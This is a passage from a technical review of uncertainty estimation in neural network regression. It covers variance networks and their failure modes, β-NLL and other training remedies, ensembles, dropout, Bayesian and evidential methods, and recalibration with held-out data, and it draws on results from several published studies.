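Seitzer and colleagues trained a variance network on a simple sine curve,

y = 0.4 × sin(2πx) + noise

where the noise was normal with standard deviation 0.01. After 10 million updates with the Gaussian NLL, the network still fitted part of the curve badly. With the squared error, it reached the best possible fit in 100,000 updates. The failure persisted across optimisers and most combinations of network size and learning rate, although larger networks tended to do better.

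Training first finds roughly the best straight line through the data, and the variance output adjusts to the residuals. Errors above and below the line balance, so little pushes the network away from this fit. Eventually it starts to follow the curve at the left end. The residuals there shrink, and so does the predicted variance. Because the loss divides each error in the mean by the predicted variance, the well-fitted part then dominates the gradient. A point with a predicted σ of 0.3, about what a flat line through this curve leaves, counts

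(0.3 / 0.01)² = 900

times less than a point with a predicted σ of 0.01.

The larger error at the badly fitted point does not make up for its smaller weight. If each residual equals its predicted σ, the pull on the mean is σ/σ², or 1/σ, which is 100 at the well-fitted point and only 3.3 at the badly fitted one. Under squared error the pulls are 0.01 and 0.3, so training with that loss concentrates on the largest errors.

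Weighting by 1/σ² has the same effect on the mean as drawing training points with probability proportional to 1/σ². In the sine experiment, the chance of drawing a given point from the badly fitted region fell from about 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 100,000. Coverage would not reveal the problem, because the predicted variance grows to include the error in the mean, so the intervals in that region contain the targets but are about 30 times too wide.

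A variance network can also fail to fit isolated points. Stirn, Wessels and colleagues (2022), in *Faithful Heteroscedastic Regression with Neural Networks*, simulated 498 points with inputs between 2.5 and 7.5, and added one point at 0.5 and another at 9.5. A network trained on squared error fitted both isolated points, but the variance network quickly raised its variance at 9.5 and never corrected the mean there. Zhou, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Homoscedasticity*, argue that the same thing happens when some target values are rare, such as very old ages in a collection of photographs labelled by age.

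### The β-NLL loss

Seitzer and colleagues' remedy, β-NLL, multiplies each point's loss by σ^(2β), where β is a setting between 0 and 1. The training program treats this factor as a constant when it computes gradients, an operation known as stop-gradient. Otherwise the network could lower the loss by changing the factor itself. The gradients become

for μ: (μ − y) / σ^(2−2β)

for σ²: ( σ² − (y − μ)² ) / ( 2σ^(4−2β) )

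The weights of the two points above now differ by a factor of 30^(2−2β). This is 900 at β = 0 (the ordinary NLL), 30 at β = 0.5, and 1 at β = 1, where the mean receives the same gradient as under squared error. The weighting does not change where the expected gradients are zero, so the true mean and variance are still the optimum for a sufficiently flexible network. But β-NLL no longer measures the quality of the fit, so the ordinary NLL is needed to monitor training.

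Both β = 0.5 and β = 1 solved the sine problem. On 12 public data sets, Seitzer and colleagues counted how often each loss had the lowest error in the mean or was statistically tied for it. The ordinary NLL did so on five, β = 0.5 on seven, β = 1 on nine and squared error on all 12. By likelihood, the counts for the three variance networks were three for the ordinary NLL, five for β = 0.5 and two for β = 1, so β = 1 gives up some quality in the variance. Seitzer and colleagues recommend 0.5 as a starting point, although in Stirn and colleagues' simulation it did not fully remove the problem at the isolated point, while β = 1 did.

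Giving less weight to points with high predicted variance is sensible if they are noisy but harmful if they are just hard to fit. In data on a sliding object, a network trained with the ordinary NLL fitted the points with non-trivial physical interactions poorly, and these mattered most for the task. Setting β = 0.5 cut the error in the mean on this data from 0.0192 to 0.0064.

Zhou and colleagues go further and increase the weight of uncertain points. Their loss for the mean is

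(1 + w × σ) × (y − μ)² / 2

where w is larger for rarer target values and σ again counts as a constant. Together with a second change, which shapes the network's features, this gave the best results on rare targets in three data sets by two of three error measures. The drawback is that σ also rises with noise, so among equally rare targets the noisiest ones get the most weight.

### Variance collapse

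Neglect makes intervals too wide, but a network with enough parameters can also make them far too narrow. Its predicted mean can fit the training targets exactly, noise included. The variance that minimises the loss at a training point is the squared residual, so the variances shrink to zero as the residuals do. Once a residual is zero, that point's loss is just ½ log σ², which has no lower bound. Its slope with respect to σ² is 1/(2σ²), so the push towards zero gets stronger as the variance shrinks.

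Wong-Toi, Boyd and colleagues (2025) explain in *On the Effect of Regularization on Nonparametric Mean-Variance Regression* that the loss can fall without limit if the mean passes exactly through even one training target and the variance can shrink there. The fault lies in the loss itself, since the optimiser is minimising it correctly.

Suppose that the training residuals have a standard deviation of 0.1 and the network predicts exactly this, but residuals on new data are normal with a standard deviation of 0.5. The stated 90% interval is μ ± 0.16, only a third of a true standard deviation on each side, and it covers about 26% of new targets. The average NLL on new data, leaving out the constant, is

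log 0.1 + 0.5² / (2 × 0.1²) = 10.2

compared with −0.2 for the correct variance. If the training residuals shrink further, to 0.01, coverage falls to 2.6% and the NLL rises to about 1,245.

Jordahn and colleagues found this kind of collapse in networks trained on QM9, a collection of small molecules with computed properties. For one of these properties, the internal energy U0, plain variance networks had an average NLL of 28.5 on test molecules. Multiplying all variances by one constant, fitted on held-out data, reduced it to −2.93. This drop implies that the correction made the predicted standard deviations about eight times larger. Networks for house prices and song release years needed much less correction. Jordahn and colleagues suggest that training on the house and song data stopped before the networks had fitted the noise.

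The collapsed variances were often still larger for cases with larger likely errors, which is why multiplying them all by a single constant helps so much. But rescaling can't restore differences between cases that the network never learned or has lost. On U0 and three related energies, the jointly trained networks' rescaled variances were nearly the same for every molecule, or poorly calibrated.

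### Features that suit the mean but not the variance

In most variance networks, the mean and variance are two outputs on shared hidden layers. Jordahn and colleagues illustrate the risk with two inputs and

y = a × x₁ + b × x₂² × ε

where ε is standard normal noise. The first input alone sets the mean, and the second alone sets the spread. If only the mean shapes the hidden layers, nothing in the training rewards them for keeping x₂. A variance output on top of those layers then can't tell quiet inputs from noisy ones.

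In the earlier example with two noise levels, the best such output predicts the average variance, 5, for every input. Its 90% intervals cover 89% of targets overall but only 78% of those in the noisy half.

In *Effective Bayesian Heteroscedastic Regression with Deep Neural Networks*, Immer, Palumbo and colleagues (2023) rotated pictures of handwritten digits by a random angle and used the angle plus noise as the target. The digit determined the standard deviation of the noise, from 1 degree for a zero to 100 degrees for a nine. A network therefore needs only the angle to predict the mean, but must recognise the digit to predict the variance. After training, they fitted a linear classifier to identify the digit from the last hidden layer. The classifier was right 52% of the time for a network with constant variance, and 72% for one trained with β-NLL at β = 0.5, in which the variance also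 shapes the hidden layers.

The last hidden layer can also contain information about the variance in a form that the variance output can't use. This output usually applies softplus to a weighted sum of features, so it can only rise in one direction through the space of features and can't represent a variance that grows in all directions away from a central region. Jordahn and colleagues replaced it with a small network, fitted on held-out data, that took as input the last hidden layer of a network trained only to predict the mean. On 10 of 13 targets, this eliminated the last layer's disadvantage relative to the best earlier layer, so the last layer still contained the information. The results suggested that the information was gone on only two targets, one molecular energy and the ages of people in photographs.

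### Separating the mean from the variance in training

The oldest remedy is to train in phases. In 1994 Nix and Weigend trained the mean first, then the variance on separate data, and finally both together. *Reliable training and estimation of variance networks* notes that a single target gives no information about the variance at an input unless the mean there is known, in which case the squared residual is a noisy estimate of the variance. The method therefore trains the mean alone at first, then alternates between the mean and the variance, holding one fixed while it updates the other. It also builds batches from neighbouring points and uses a Student-t output.

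The full combination had the best likelihood on 10 of 13 public data sets, and the plain variance network was the worst on all of them. When the researchers added the ingredients one at a time on four data sets, the batches of neighbours and the Student-t output helped most, so the alternation seems to matter less. Users have to choose how long to train the mean alone. Alternating also does not prevent collapse if the mean has fitted the noise, because the variance is still fitted to the training residuals. *Cooperative Bayesian and variance networks disentangle aleatoric and epistemic uncertainties* (2025) pairs a variance network with a Bayesian network and reports that this improves the mean.

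Stirn and colleagues instead separate the gradients so that the mean and variance outputs can train at the same time on shared layers. They multiply the gradient for the mean by the predicted variance, which turns it into the squared-error gradient. They also block the variance output's gradient from reaching the shared layers. The shared layers and the mean output then receive the same updates as in a network without a variance output, so the two networks end with the same mean if they start from the same parameters.

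Stirn and colleagues compared this method with others on 11 public data sets, with targets scaled to a standard deviation of 1. On the naval data, training with the plain NLL gave a typical error in the mean of 0.533, compared with 0.025 for squared error and therefore also for gradient separation. On the yacht data, the errors were 0.657 and 0.023. Either of the method's two changes alone left the mean less accurate than squared error did on most data sets.

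This guarantee also prevents the mean from being better than the squared-error fit, even where weighting by the noise would help. Collapse remains possible. On the Boston house prices, the average NLL on held-out data was 17.4 with gradient separation, compared with 2.0 for plain training and 1.0 for a fixed variance of 1. The method is also prone to the feature problem, because the variance has no influence on the shared layers. In the rotated-digit test, the classifier's accuracy was 51% with gradient separation, no better than with constant variance.

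On a harder version of that test, with rotated pictures of clothing, gradient separation had a lower likelihood than the constant-variance network. Its typical error in the predicted angle was 51.8 degrees, almost exactly what a network would get by predicting the same angle for every picture. Immer and colleagues attribute the lower likelihood to the restrictions on the variance, but the variance output can't affect the mean in this method, so at least part of the failure must have another cause, perhaps the regularisation strength.

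### Natural parameters

Immer and colleagues change what the network outputs. Instead of a mean and a variance, it predicts the two natural parameters of the normal distribution,

η₁ = μ / σ² and η₂ = −1 / (2σ²)

The Gaussian NLL is convex in this pair, which is not true of the mean and variance. Its gradients are

for η₁: μ − y

for η₂: σ² + μ² − y²

Neither is divided by the variance, so a high predicted variance no longer weakens the signal. But the mean is now a ratio of the outputs, −η₁/(2η₂), so an error in η₂ shifts the mean as well as the variance. This may explain why the natural parameters gave the least accurate predictions on noise-free data in a physics study, *Amplitude Uncertainties Everywhere All at Once* (2025). Squared error did better, and the ordinary Gaussian NLL did best.

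Immer and colleagues combine the natural parameters with a separate penalty on each layer's weights, and learn the penalties' strengths during training, without validation data. On eight public data sets, the ordinary mean and variance outputs had the highest likelihood on five and the natural parameters on three. In all five cases, the ordinary outputs were combined with the learned penalties and averaging over plausible parameter values. Without that averaging, the ordinary outputs sometimes failed badly. On the naval data their average NLL was 10.9, compared with −6.7 for the natural parameters. The natural parameters seem to make training steadier, while regularisation and averaging matter at least as much for the final fit.

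### Separate penalties for the mean and the variance

Wong-Toi and colleagues use separate networks for the mean and for the precision, 1/σ², and penalise the weights of each:

ρ × NLL + (1 − ρ) × ( γ × ‖mean weights‖² + (1 − γ) × ‖precision weights‖² )

Here ρ, between 0 and 1, sets the importance of fitting the data, and γ is the share of the penalty that falls on the mean. They prove, for an idealised version of the problem, that penalising only the mean or only the precision is not enough. Penalising only the precision lets the mean pass through every target while a constant variance shrinks to zero. Penalising only the mean lets the variance shrink wherever the mean meets a target.

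An earlier version of the work, *Understanding Pathologies of Deep Heteroskedastic Regression* (2023), derives what the best fit must satisfy when the penalties act on the slopes of the two functions. For a single input, the conditions are

(μ − y) / σ² = 2kγ × μ″ / p

(μ − y)² = σ² + 4k(1 − γ) × (1/σ²)″ / p

where k = (1 − ρ)/ρ, p is the density of the inputs, and the two strokes mark the second derivative, a measure of curvature. Without penalties, k is zero. The first condition then makes every residual zero, and the second makes every variance zero, which is the collapse described above. With penalties, the mean can miss the targets where following them would require it to bend sharply. The penalties have less effect where data are dense, because p is large there.

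Varying ρ and γ produces a map of fits with five regions.

| Setting | Predicted mean | Predicted variance |
|---|---|---|
| Low ρ | Nearly flat | Nearly constant |
| Higher ρ, penalty mostly on the mean | Nearly flat | Treats the signal as noise |
| Almost no penalty on the mean | Passes through nearly all targets | Collapses |
| Almost no penalty on the precision | Misses some targets | Spikes that follow single residuals |
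| Between these extremes | Follows the main trend | Follows real differences in noise |

The last region is fairly narrow, and some of its borders are sharp, so a small change in a setting can produce a completely different fit. Repeated training runs with the same settings also gave substantially different results. The theory reduces the search from two settings to one, but that one still needs tuning. Jordahn and colleagues object that even this kind of tuning is often infeasible for large models. They also doubt that penalising the mean is the right approach, because very large networks can predict new cases well even after fitting every training target.

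### Fitting the variance after training

Jordahn and colleagues avoid joint training. They train a network for the mean with squared error, freeze it, and then use held-out data to fit a separate variance output to each of several hidden layers. Each output applies softplus to a weighted sum of its layer's features and is trained with the Gaussian NLL. Combining the resulting normal distributions with equal weights gives the shared-mean mixture from the previous section. The variance does not collapse because it is fitted to residuals from data that the mean network was not trained on. Fitting it also can't change the mean, which is frozen, and the earlier layers may still contain information that the last one has lost.

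They compared this method with four kinds of joint training on the 13 targets introduced earlier, ten of which are QM9 properties. They rescaled the variances of every jointly trained network using the same held-out data. The table gives the average test NLL for six of the 13 targets (lower is better).

| Target | Constant variance | Plain NLL | Natural parameters | β-NLL | Gradient separation | Fitted after training |
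|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Internal energy U0 | −2.85 | −2.93 | −2.98 | −2.86 | −2.32 | −3.46 |
| HOMO energy (an electron level) | −1.69 | −1.94 | −1.91 | −1.92 | −1.72 | −1.96 |
| Polarisability | −0.41 | −1.36 | −1.29 | −1.40 | −0.67 | −1.04 |
| Age in photographs | 3.43 | 3.37 | 3.41 | 3.32 | 3.60 | 3.25 |
| California house prices | 0.66 | 0.55 | 0.60 | 0.43 | 0.49 | 0.52 |
| Song release year | 3.60 | 3.38 | 3.38 | 3.35 | 3.38 | 3.36 |

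Fitting the variance afterwards gave the clearest gains on U0 and the three related energies, where it was the only method whose variances were well calibrated and differed between molecules. β-NLL was better on polarisability, house prices and, by a small margin, release years. Its advantage on polarisability probably comes more from the predicted mean than from the variance. The squared-error networks had an average error of 0.077 on polarisability, with a standard error of 0.026 over three runs, while the plain variance networks had 0.044. At least one squared-error run must have gone badly, and fitting the variance afterwards leaves the mean unchanged.

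The method needs few held-out cases. For the internal energy at room temperature, 200 molecules were enough to beat the jointly trained networks. It also works on models too large to retrain. On two networks trained on 100 million molecular structures, using it instead of a constant variance lowered the NLL from 0.29 to −1.36 and from −0.35 to −1.94. More complex variance outputs did not generally do better, and some failed badly unless the penalty on their weights was well chosen.

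A good likelihood doesn't guarantee the best intervals. Jordahn and colleagues also ranked nine methods by interval score on each target. A single normal variance fitted to all the layers at once had the best average rank, 2.0, followed by β-NLL with 3.2 and the mixture with 3.6. Plain training had 6.0, and gradient separation came last with 7.9. But the single normal output was less reliable by likelihood. On one of the two large networks, its average NLL was 2.07, worse than that of a constant variance.

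### Does learning a variance harm the mean?

The studies disagree about whether training neglects poorly fitted points. Jordahn and colleagues mostly did not see this neglect, and they found that the older methods performed strongly once the variances were corrected with a constant. Plain training gave 4% to 7% more error in the predicted mean than training on squared error for the four related energies, but less error for several other targets. In *Halo*, Cataldo (2026) reports that learning a scale improves point forecasts. He added a scale output to three forecasting networks and tested them on electricity prices in five markets. The error fell in 28 of 30 comparisons, and the average squared error fell by 2.6% to 16.5%, depending on the network.

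The table divides the variance network's typical error in the mean by that of the same kind of network trained on squared error. Values above 1 mean that learning a variance made the mean worse. The figures for Jordahn and colleagues use absolute errors, and the others use root mean squared errors.

| Study and data | Weight on each error | Error relative to squared error |
|---|---|---|
| Stirn and colleagues, naval | 1/σ² | 21.6 |
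| Stirn and colleagues, naval | 1/σ | 6.4 |
| Stirn and colleagues, red wine | 1/σ² | 1.00 |
| Seitzer and colleagues, energy | 1/σ² | 2.4 |
| Seitzer and colleagues, energy | 1/σ | 1.2 |
| Jordahn and colleagues, U0 | 1/σ² | 1.04 |
| Jordahn and colleagues, house prices | 1/σ² | 0.94 |
| Cataldo, five markets, TimeXer network | 1/σ | 0.99 |

Part of the difference may come from how much noise the data contain. When the noise is tiny compared with the signal, the predicted σ can differ greatly between well-fitted and badly fitted points during training. On the naval data, the best error is a fortieth of the target's standard deviation, so the weights can differ by a factor of 1,600. On the red wine ratings, even the best method has an error of 0.77 standard deviations, so the weights can't differ much and plain training does no harm. But low noise isn't sufficient for the failure. Plain training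 also did little harm on another of Stirn and colleagues' data sets with very small errors, and the QM9 properties, which are calculated, have practically no measurement noise.

The size of the network and the stopping rule could explain the QM9 results. Jordahn and colleagues used networks large enough to fit every training point, so no region had to stay poorly fitted. They trained for up to 1,000 passes and kept the version whose mean had the lowest error on held-out data. They suspect that many reports of poor means come from stopping when the held-out NLL is lowest. Variance collapse raises that NLL, possibly long before the mean has stopped improving. Early stopping can't explain the sine experiment, which ran for 10 million updates, about nine times as many as the QM9 networks.

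Halo doesn't use the plain Gaussian NLL, so it conflicts less with Seitzer and colleagues than it first appears to. Its Gaussian version is β-NLL with β = 0.5, which weights errors by 1/σ. Its other version assumes Laplace noise with scale b, which weights the gradient for the location by 1/b. For scales of 0.3 and 0.01, the weights therefore differ by a factor of 30 in both versions, compared with 900 under the plain Gaussian NLL.

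Electricity prices also alternate between calm and volatile periods, so a network that gives less weight to volatile periods can estimate the mean more precisely, as in Nix and Weigend's simulation. Cataldo attributes the conflict with Stirn and colleagues to their models having no such signal to learn from. But they also tested images with added noise whose pattern depended on the class, and plain training still gave a much worse mean than squared error, so varying noise isn't enough to produce a gain, though it may be necessary.

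The evidence for the gain is limited. Every figure in Halo comes from a single training run, and the 30 comparisons are not independent because they use two error measures on the same 15 pairs of network and market. For the network that improved most, more than half of the fall in average squared error came from the German market. Repeating the experiment with several runs and with the plain Gaussian NLL would show whether the gain is real and whether it depends on the milder weighting.

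## Adding uncertainty about the model: ensembles, dropout and Bayesian networks

If we train the same variance network twice from different random starting weights, the two fitted means will differ. Each network's variance describes how far targets scatter around its own mean, so neither variance reflects this difference. Quantile networks have the same problem, because their outputs don't show whether a thousand training rows lie nearby or none. Both kinds of network estimate the noise but not the uncertainty about the function itself, except where errors in the function show up in the training residuals. The usual remedy is to produce several plausible functions and widen the interval where they differ.

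### Deep ensembles

In *Simple and Scalable Predictive Uncertainty Estimation using Deep Ensembles*, Lakshminarayanan, Pritzel and Blundell (2016) train several variance networks, five by default, on the full training set. The networks differ only in their starting weights and the order of their training data. Giving each network its own random sample of the rows, drawn with replacement, made the results worse. Such a sample contains only about 63% of the distinct rows.

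The M predicted normal distributions form a mixture with equal weights, whose mean and variance are

μ* = (1/M) × Σ μₘ

σ*² = (1/M) × Σ σₘ² + (1/M) × Σ (μₘ − μ*)²

The combined variance is therefore the average predicted variance plus the variance of the means. Suppose two members predict means of 1 and 3, each with variance 1. The combined mean is 2, the average variance is 1 and the variance of the means is 1, so the combined variance is 2. The half-width of the 90% interval grows from 1.645 to 1.645 × √2 = 2.33. This calculation treats the mixture as a single normal distribution, as Lakshminarayanan and colleagues do for convenience. The mixture's exact 90% interval has a half-width of 2.28.

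A common shortcut is to train the networks on squared error and measure uncertainty only by how much their predictions differ. This omits the noise in the data, and in a small test with 20 training points it gave worse uncertainty estimates than a learned variance. The turbine ensemble with 35% coverage probably omitted the noise too.

### Averaging distributions or quantiles

The members can also be combined by averaging their quantiles. In the example, the 0.95 quantiles are 2.64 and 4.64, which average 3.64, and the 0.05 quantiles average 0.36. The interval is 2 ± 1.64, no wider than a single member's, because the disagreement shifts both ends of each member's interval by the same amount and so cancels out of the width. *Aggregating distribution forecasts from deep ensembles* (Schulz and Lerch, 2022) explains that, for normal distributions, averaging the quantiles gives a normal distribution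 whose standard deviation is the mean of the members' standard deviations. Its variance is never larger than the mixture's.

The narrower interval from averaging the members' quantiles can be better than the one from mixing their distributions. If each member is well calibrated, its variance already allows for its own errors, and the mixture counts part of those errors again as disagreement between members, which makes its interval too wide. In simulations and a study of wind gusts, Schulz and Lerch found that averaging quantiles worked better than mixing distributions. Simple quantile averages have also won several forecasting competitions, according to *Flexible Model Aggregation for Quantile Regression* (2021). But if the members' intervals are too narrow, averaging their quantiles leaves the combined interval too narrow, while mixing their distributions adds some of the missing width.

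### Defining the two uncertainties by a score

Fishkov and colleagues define noise and model uncertainty through a proper score S, where lower is better. Let P be the true distribution of the target at an input and P̂ the predicted one. Then

total risk = S(P̂, P), the expected score of the prediction

Bayes risk = S(P, P), the expected score of a perfect prediction

excess risk = S(P̂, P) − S(P, P)

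The Bayes risk measures noise uncertainty, because no prediction can do better on average, and the excess risk measures model uncertainty. For squared error, the Bayes risk is the noise variance and the excess risk is the squared error of the predicted mean. For the negative log-likelihood, the Bayes risk is the entropy of P and the excess risk is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how far P̂ is from P.

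Fishkov and colleagues use the ensemble members in place of P, which is unknown. With squared error, this gives the same two parts as the mixture formula. With the log-likelihood, it measures disagreement relative to the noise. For example, if two members have means of 1 and 3, the estimated excess risk is 1 when both variances are 1, but only 0.25 when both are 4. The squared-error version is more convenient for intervals because its parts add up to a variance. Both versions only compare the members with each other, so an error they all share adds nothing to the estimated excess risk.

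### Dropout and Bayesian networks

In 2016, Gal and Ghahramani proposed leaving dropout on during prediction as well as training, so that each pass through the network switches off different units and gives a slightly different output. The mixture formula then combines 50 or 100 passes as if they were ensemble members.

The dropout rate p has a direct effect on the spread. Consider dropout in the last hidden layer only, and let cᵢ be the amount that unit i contributes to the prediction. The program scales up the remaining units to keep the average prediction the same, and the variance between passes is

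p/(1 − p) × Σ cᵢ²

If 50 units contribute 0.1 each, the prediction is 5, and its standard deviation is 0.24 at a dropout rate of p = 0.1 and 0.46 at p = 0.3. If 200 units contribute 0.025 each, the prediction is still 5 but the standard deviation is half as large. The number of training rows and the actual error affect the spread only through the fitted weights, so the spread need not match the error.

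Concrete dropout learns the rates by gradient descent. Chavare (2026), in *Uncertainty Quantification for AI-Driven Crash Simulation Surrogates*, used it in a network that predicts how a car's bumper beam deforms, and describes the resulting uncertainty estimates as hyperparameter-free. However, the loss includes the term

λ × Σ ( p log p + (1 − p) log(1 − p) )

which is lowest when every rate is 0.5. This term pushes the rates up, while fitting the data generally pushes them down. The balance depends on λ, which Chavare set to 0.001, so the user still makes a choice that affects the width.

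A Bayesian network has a probability distribution for each weight instead of a single value. In the variational version, known as Bayes by Backprop, training adjusts a mean and a standard deviation for every weight. The loss is the expected negative log-likelihood plus a penalty for moving away from the prior, a distribution chosen before training. To make a prediction, the program draws many sets of weights and combines their outputs.

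A model with one weight shows what the prior does. Let y = wx plus noise with standard deviation 1, and let the prior for w be normal with standard deviation s. After training, the variance of w is

1 / ( 1/s² + Σ x² )

If Σ x² is 1,000, the standard deviation of w is 0.032 for s = 1 and 0.030 for s = 0.1. If Σ x² is only 1, they are 0.71 and 0.10. The prior therefore matters most where data are scarce, which is also where model uncertainty matters most. Variational networks also usually treat the weights as independent, which tends to make the spread too small.

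### When ensembles cover too much or too little

Suppose each ensemble member's error is b + eₘ, where b is shared by all members and the eₘ are independent with mean zero and variance v. The average of M members then has an expected squared error of b² + v/M. Disagreement between the members adds v(M − 1)/M to the predicted variance on average. If the predicted noise is correct, intervals from five members are too wide when b² is below 0.6v and too narrow when it is above.

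For example, if the noise variance is 1 and v is 0.5, the 90% intervals from five members cover about 94% of targets when the members share no error. If they share an error that varies between inputs with variance 1, the intervals cover about 82%. Adding members doesn't remove the shared error. Some shared error is likely because the members have the same architecture and are trained on the same rows, with the same noise.

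Chavare's crash predictions are an extreme case. Ten networks without variance outputs gave 95% intervals that covered only 42% of the simulated displacements, with a mean width of 7.65 mm. For one beam, the interval was 2.4 mm wide and covered 5%, because nine of the ten networks predicted almost the same wrong curve. The dropout network's intervals covered 100%, with a mean width of 13.75 mm, but its average error was 4.5%, compared with 2.9% for the ten networks. The test used only five beams, and for three of them the listed thickness of one steel part is outside the stated design range.

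Zhan, Hu and colleagues (2026) tested small training sets more broadly in *Unstable Rankings in Bayesian Deep Learning Evaluation*. They drew 50 random training sets of each size and measured the coverage of 90% intervals.

| Data set | Training rows | One variance network | Ensemble | Dropout | Variational Bayesian network |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Synthetic | 50 | 0.0% | 58.3% | 68.9% | 56.9% |
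| Synthetic | 500 | 4.4% | 56.2% | 84.2% | 76.5% |
| Concrete strength | 50 | 0.1% | 48.6% | 51.5% | 39.8% |
| Concrete strength | 500 | 10.8% | 38.9% | 58.6% | 55.4% |
| Robot arm (Kin8nm) | 500 | 20.2% | 69.1% | 85.4% | 72.1% |
| Building energy | 200 | 2.0% | 81.3% | 91.8% | 85.9% |
| Yacht resistance | 100 | 0.1% | 89.0% | 75.7% | 80.3% |

The single networks' predicted variances collapsed. If the ensemble members' variances collapsed too, almost all of the ensemble's interval width came from differences between the members' predictions. That would explain why more data did not help on the synthetic set. Between 50 and 500 training rows, the members' predictions moved closer together and the ensemble's mean width fell from 0.57 to 0.44, but the noise in the targets stayed the same. The mean width of the dropout intervals rose from 0.65 to 0.78. Dropout limits overfitting during training,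 which probably kept its predicted variances from collapsing as far.

Careful training gives very different results. Lawal, Pasbanigoloojeh and Bilbis (2026), in *Benchmarking uncertainty quantification for engineering regression under graded distribution shift*, tested ensembles, dropout and variational networks on seven engineering data sets. On data like the training data, each method's 95% intervals covered 96% of outcomes on average and at least 92% on every data set. Coverage fell far below this under strong shifts. The concrete data set had 525 training rows, about as many as the largest test by Zhan and colleagues.

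Lawal and colleagues stopped training early and chose the settings with the best interval score on held-out data, which favours settings whose predicted spread matches the real errors. The options included four dropout rates, from 0.05 to 0.3, and three prior standard deviations, from 0.1 to 1. Zhan and colleagues trained the single and dropout networks for a fixed 500 passes through the data. They tried three weights for the Bayesian network's prior penalty and found little effect, though they judged this by a score for whole distributions rather than by coverage. The two studies also differ in other ways, but early stopping and tuning are the most likely reasons for the gap.

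Larger ensembles are not a reliable substitute for tuning. Zhao and colleagues varied the ensemble size of pretrained tabular models from 1 to 32 and found that calibration did not improve uniformly. Where coverage moved closer to 90%, the intervals sometimes became wider. In the mixture formula, increasing the ensemble from two members to five raises the expected disagreement term from 0.5v to 0.8v, while increasing it from 16 to 32 raises the term only from 0.94v to 0.97v.

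### Deep evidential regression

Amini and colleagues proposed a method in *Deep Evidential Regression* (2019) that aims to estimate both uncertainties with one network and one pass. The network has four outputs, here called μ₀, k, a and b, which describe a distribution over possible means and variances of the target. The variance σ² follows an inverse-gamma distribution with parameters a and b. Given σ², the mean is normal around μ₀ with variance σ²/k, so k acts like a number of observations. *Multivariate Deep Evidential Regression* (2021) gives the resulting estimates as

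noise variance = b / (a − 1)

model variance = b / ( (a − 1) × k )

The training data contain targets, not their means and variances, so the network is trained using the target's distribution averaged over the possible means and variances. This is a Student-t distribution with 2a degrees of freedom, location μ₀ and squared scale b(1 + k)/(ak). The loss is its negative log-likelihood plus a penalty, λ × |y − μ₀| × (2k + a), meant to reduce k where errors are large.

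Meinert, Gawlikowski and Lavin (2022), in *The Unreasonable Effectiveness of Deep Evidential Regression*, point out that this loss can't determine all four outputs. The likelihood depends on b and k only through b(1 + k)/k. With a = 2, setting k = 1 and b = 1 gives a noise variance of 1 and a model variance of 1, while k = 9 and b = 1.8 gives 1.8 and 0.2. Both describe the same Student-t distribution, so no amount of data can distinguish them. The penalty doesn't resolve this because it always favours a smaller k, so the loss can keep falling as k goes to zero, whatever the data contain.

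The method's estimate of model uncertainty still tends to be higher where data are sparse. Meinert and colleagues trained 50 networks on a simulated curve and found that k fell fastest where early errors were large, then changed little once the fit was good. The model uncertainty therefore reflects how quickly training fitted each region, and only its relative size is meaningful. The networks also underestimated the noise, giving a standard deviation of at most about 0.7 when the true value was 3. *Is Epistemic Uncertainty Faithfully Represented by Evidential Deep Learning Methods?* (Jürgens, Meinert and colleagues, 2024) extends the criticism to classification and counts. *Are Uncertainty Quantification Capabilities of Evidential Deep Learning a Mirage?* (2024) also concludes that the method's success in regression is probably an artefact of the optimisation.

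A wrong split between noise and model uncertainty does not necessarily make the interval wrong, because the interval depends on their total. But evidential intervals have also been far too wide. In *PI3NN*, Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2021) measured practically 100% coverage for 95% intervals on five of nine public data sets, but only 83% on the yacht data. They blame the assumption of normal noise, which by itself usually changes 95% coverage by only about one percentage point. The Student-t distribution may explain more. In the simulation by Meinert and colleagues, the parameter *a* settled near 2 and the scale was close to the true noise. The total variance is then twice the noise variance, and a normal 95% interval based on it covers 99.4%.

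### PI3NN

Liu and colleagues proposed PI3NN, which trains three networks with squared error. One network, f, learns the mean, and a constant s shifts it until half of the training targets lie above it. Another, u, learns the average distance of the targets above this line, and the last, l, learns the average distance of those below. The interval is

[ f(x) + s − c₁ × l(x), f(x) + s + c₂ × u(x) ]

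For a 90% interval, a numerical search picks c₁ and c₂ so that 5% of the training targets lie beyond each end. Other levels need only a new search, and intervals for different levels can't cross.

To widen the intervals away from the data, Liu and colleagues train u and l once, set the constant in each output layer to ten times the network's average output, and train both networks again from there. The second training pulls the outputs back down where there are data but has less effect elsewhere, so the widths there tend to stay large. The extra width depends on the factor of ten, not on an estimate of the error. Liu and colleagues acknowledge that nothing guarantees how the networks behave far from the data.

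On the nine data sets, PI3NN's 95% intervals covered 94% to 95% on average over a range of settings. With the worst setting for each data set, coverage was between 87% and 96%, compared with 59% to 92% for the quality-driven loss. This suggests that PI3NN needs less tuning, but the results come from its own developers and leave out interval widths. PI3NN calculates the multipliers c₁ and c₂ from training residuals, so coverage on new data will be too low if the networks overfit.

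### Training and prediction costs

An ensemble of M networks takes M times as much training, memory and computation per prediction as one network. A variance network of the standard size for the Boston house prices has 802 parameters, so an ensemble of five has 4,010. The members can train in parallel, and if memory is short, Lakshminarayanan and colleagues suggest training one smaller network to imitate the ensemble.

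Dropout needs only one training run but many passes per prediction. Chavare's ensemble took about 10 hours to train and needed 10 passes per prediction, while the dropout network took 2.6 hours on a slower processor and needed 50. A variational network stores two numbers per weight and also needs repeated passes. Zhan and colleagues trained theirs for twice as many epochs as the dropout network. PI3NN needs one pass through each of three networks, and evidential regression needs one pass through one network.

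## Correcting intervals with held-out data, and the unevenness that remains

How often uncorrected intervals contain the target depends heavily on how the network was trained and tuned. Labelled data kept out of training can be used to measure errors in coverage and correct the intervals. Some corrections guarantee marginal coverage for any network and any noise distribution. Because marginal coverage is an average over inputs, the corrected intervals can still be too narrow for some inputs and too wide for others.

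### Recalibration and variance scaling

Suppose a network predicts a whole distribution for each case, and only 80 of 100 held-out targets lie below its 0.95 quantile. That quantile is really closer to a 0.80 quantile, and Kuleshov, Fenner and Ermon (2018), in *Accurate Uncertainties for Deep Learning Using Calibrated Regression*, relabel it accordingly. They do this for all levels at once:

1. For each calibration case, compute pᵢ = Fᵢ(yᵢ), the level at which the target falls in its own predicted distribution Fᵢ.
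2. For each pᵢ, compute the share of calibration cases whose level is at most pᵢ.
3. Fit an increasing function R to these pairs, using isotonic regression.
4. Replace every predicted distribution F(y) with R(F(y)).

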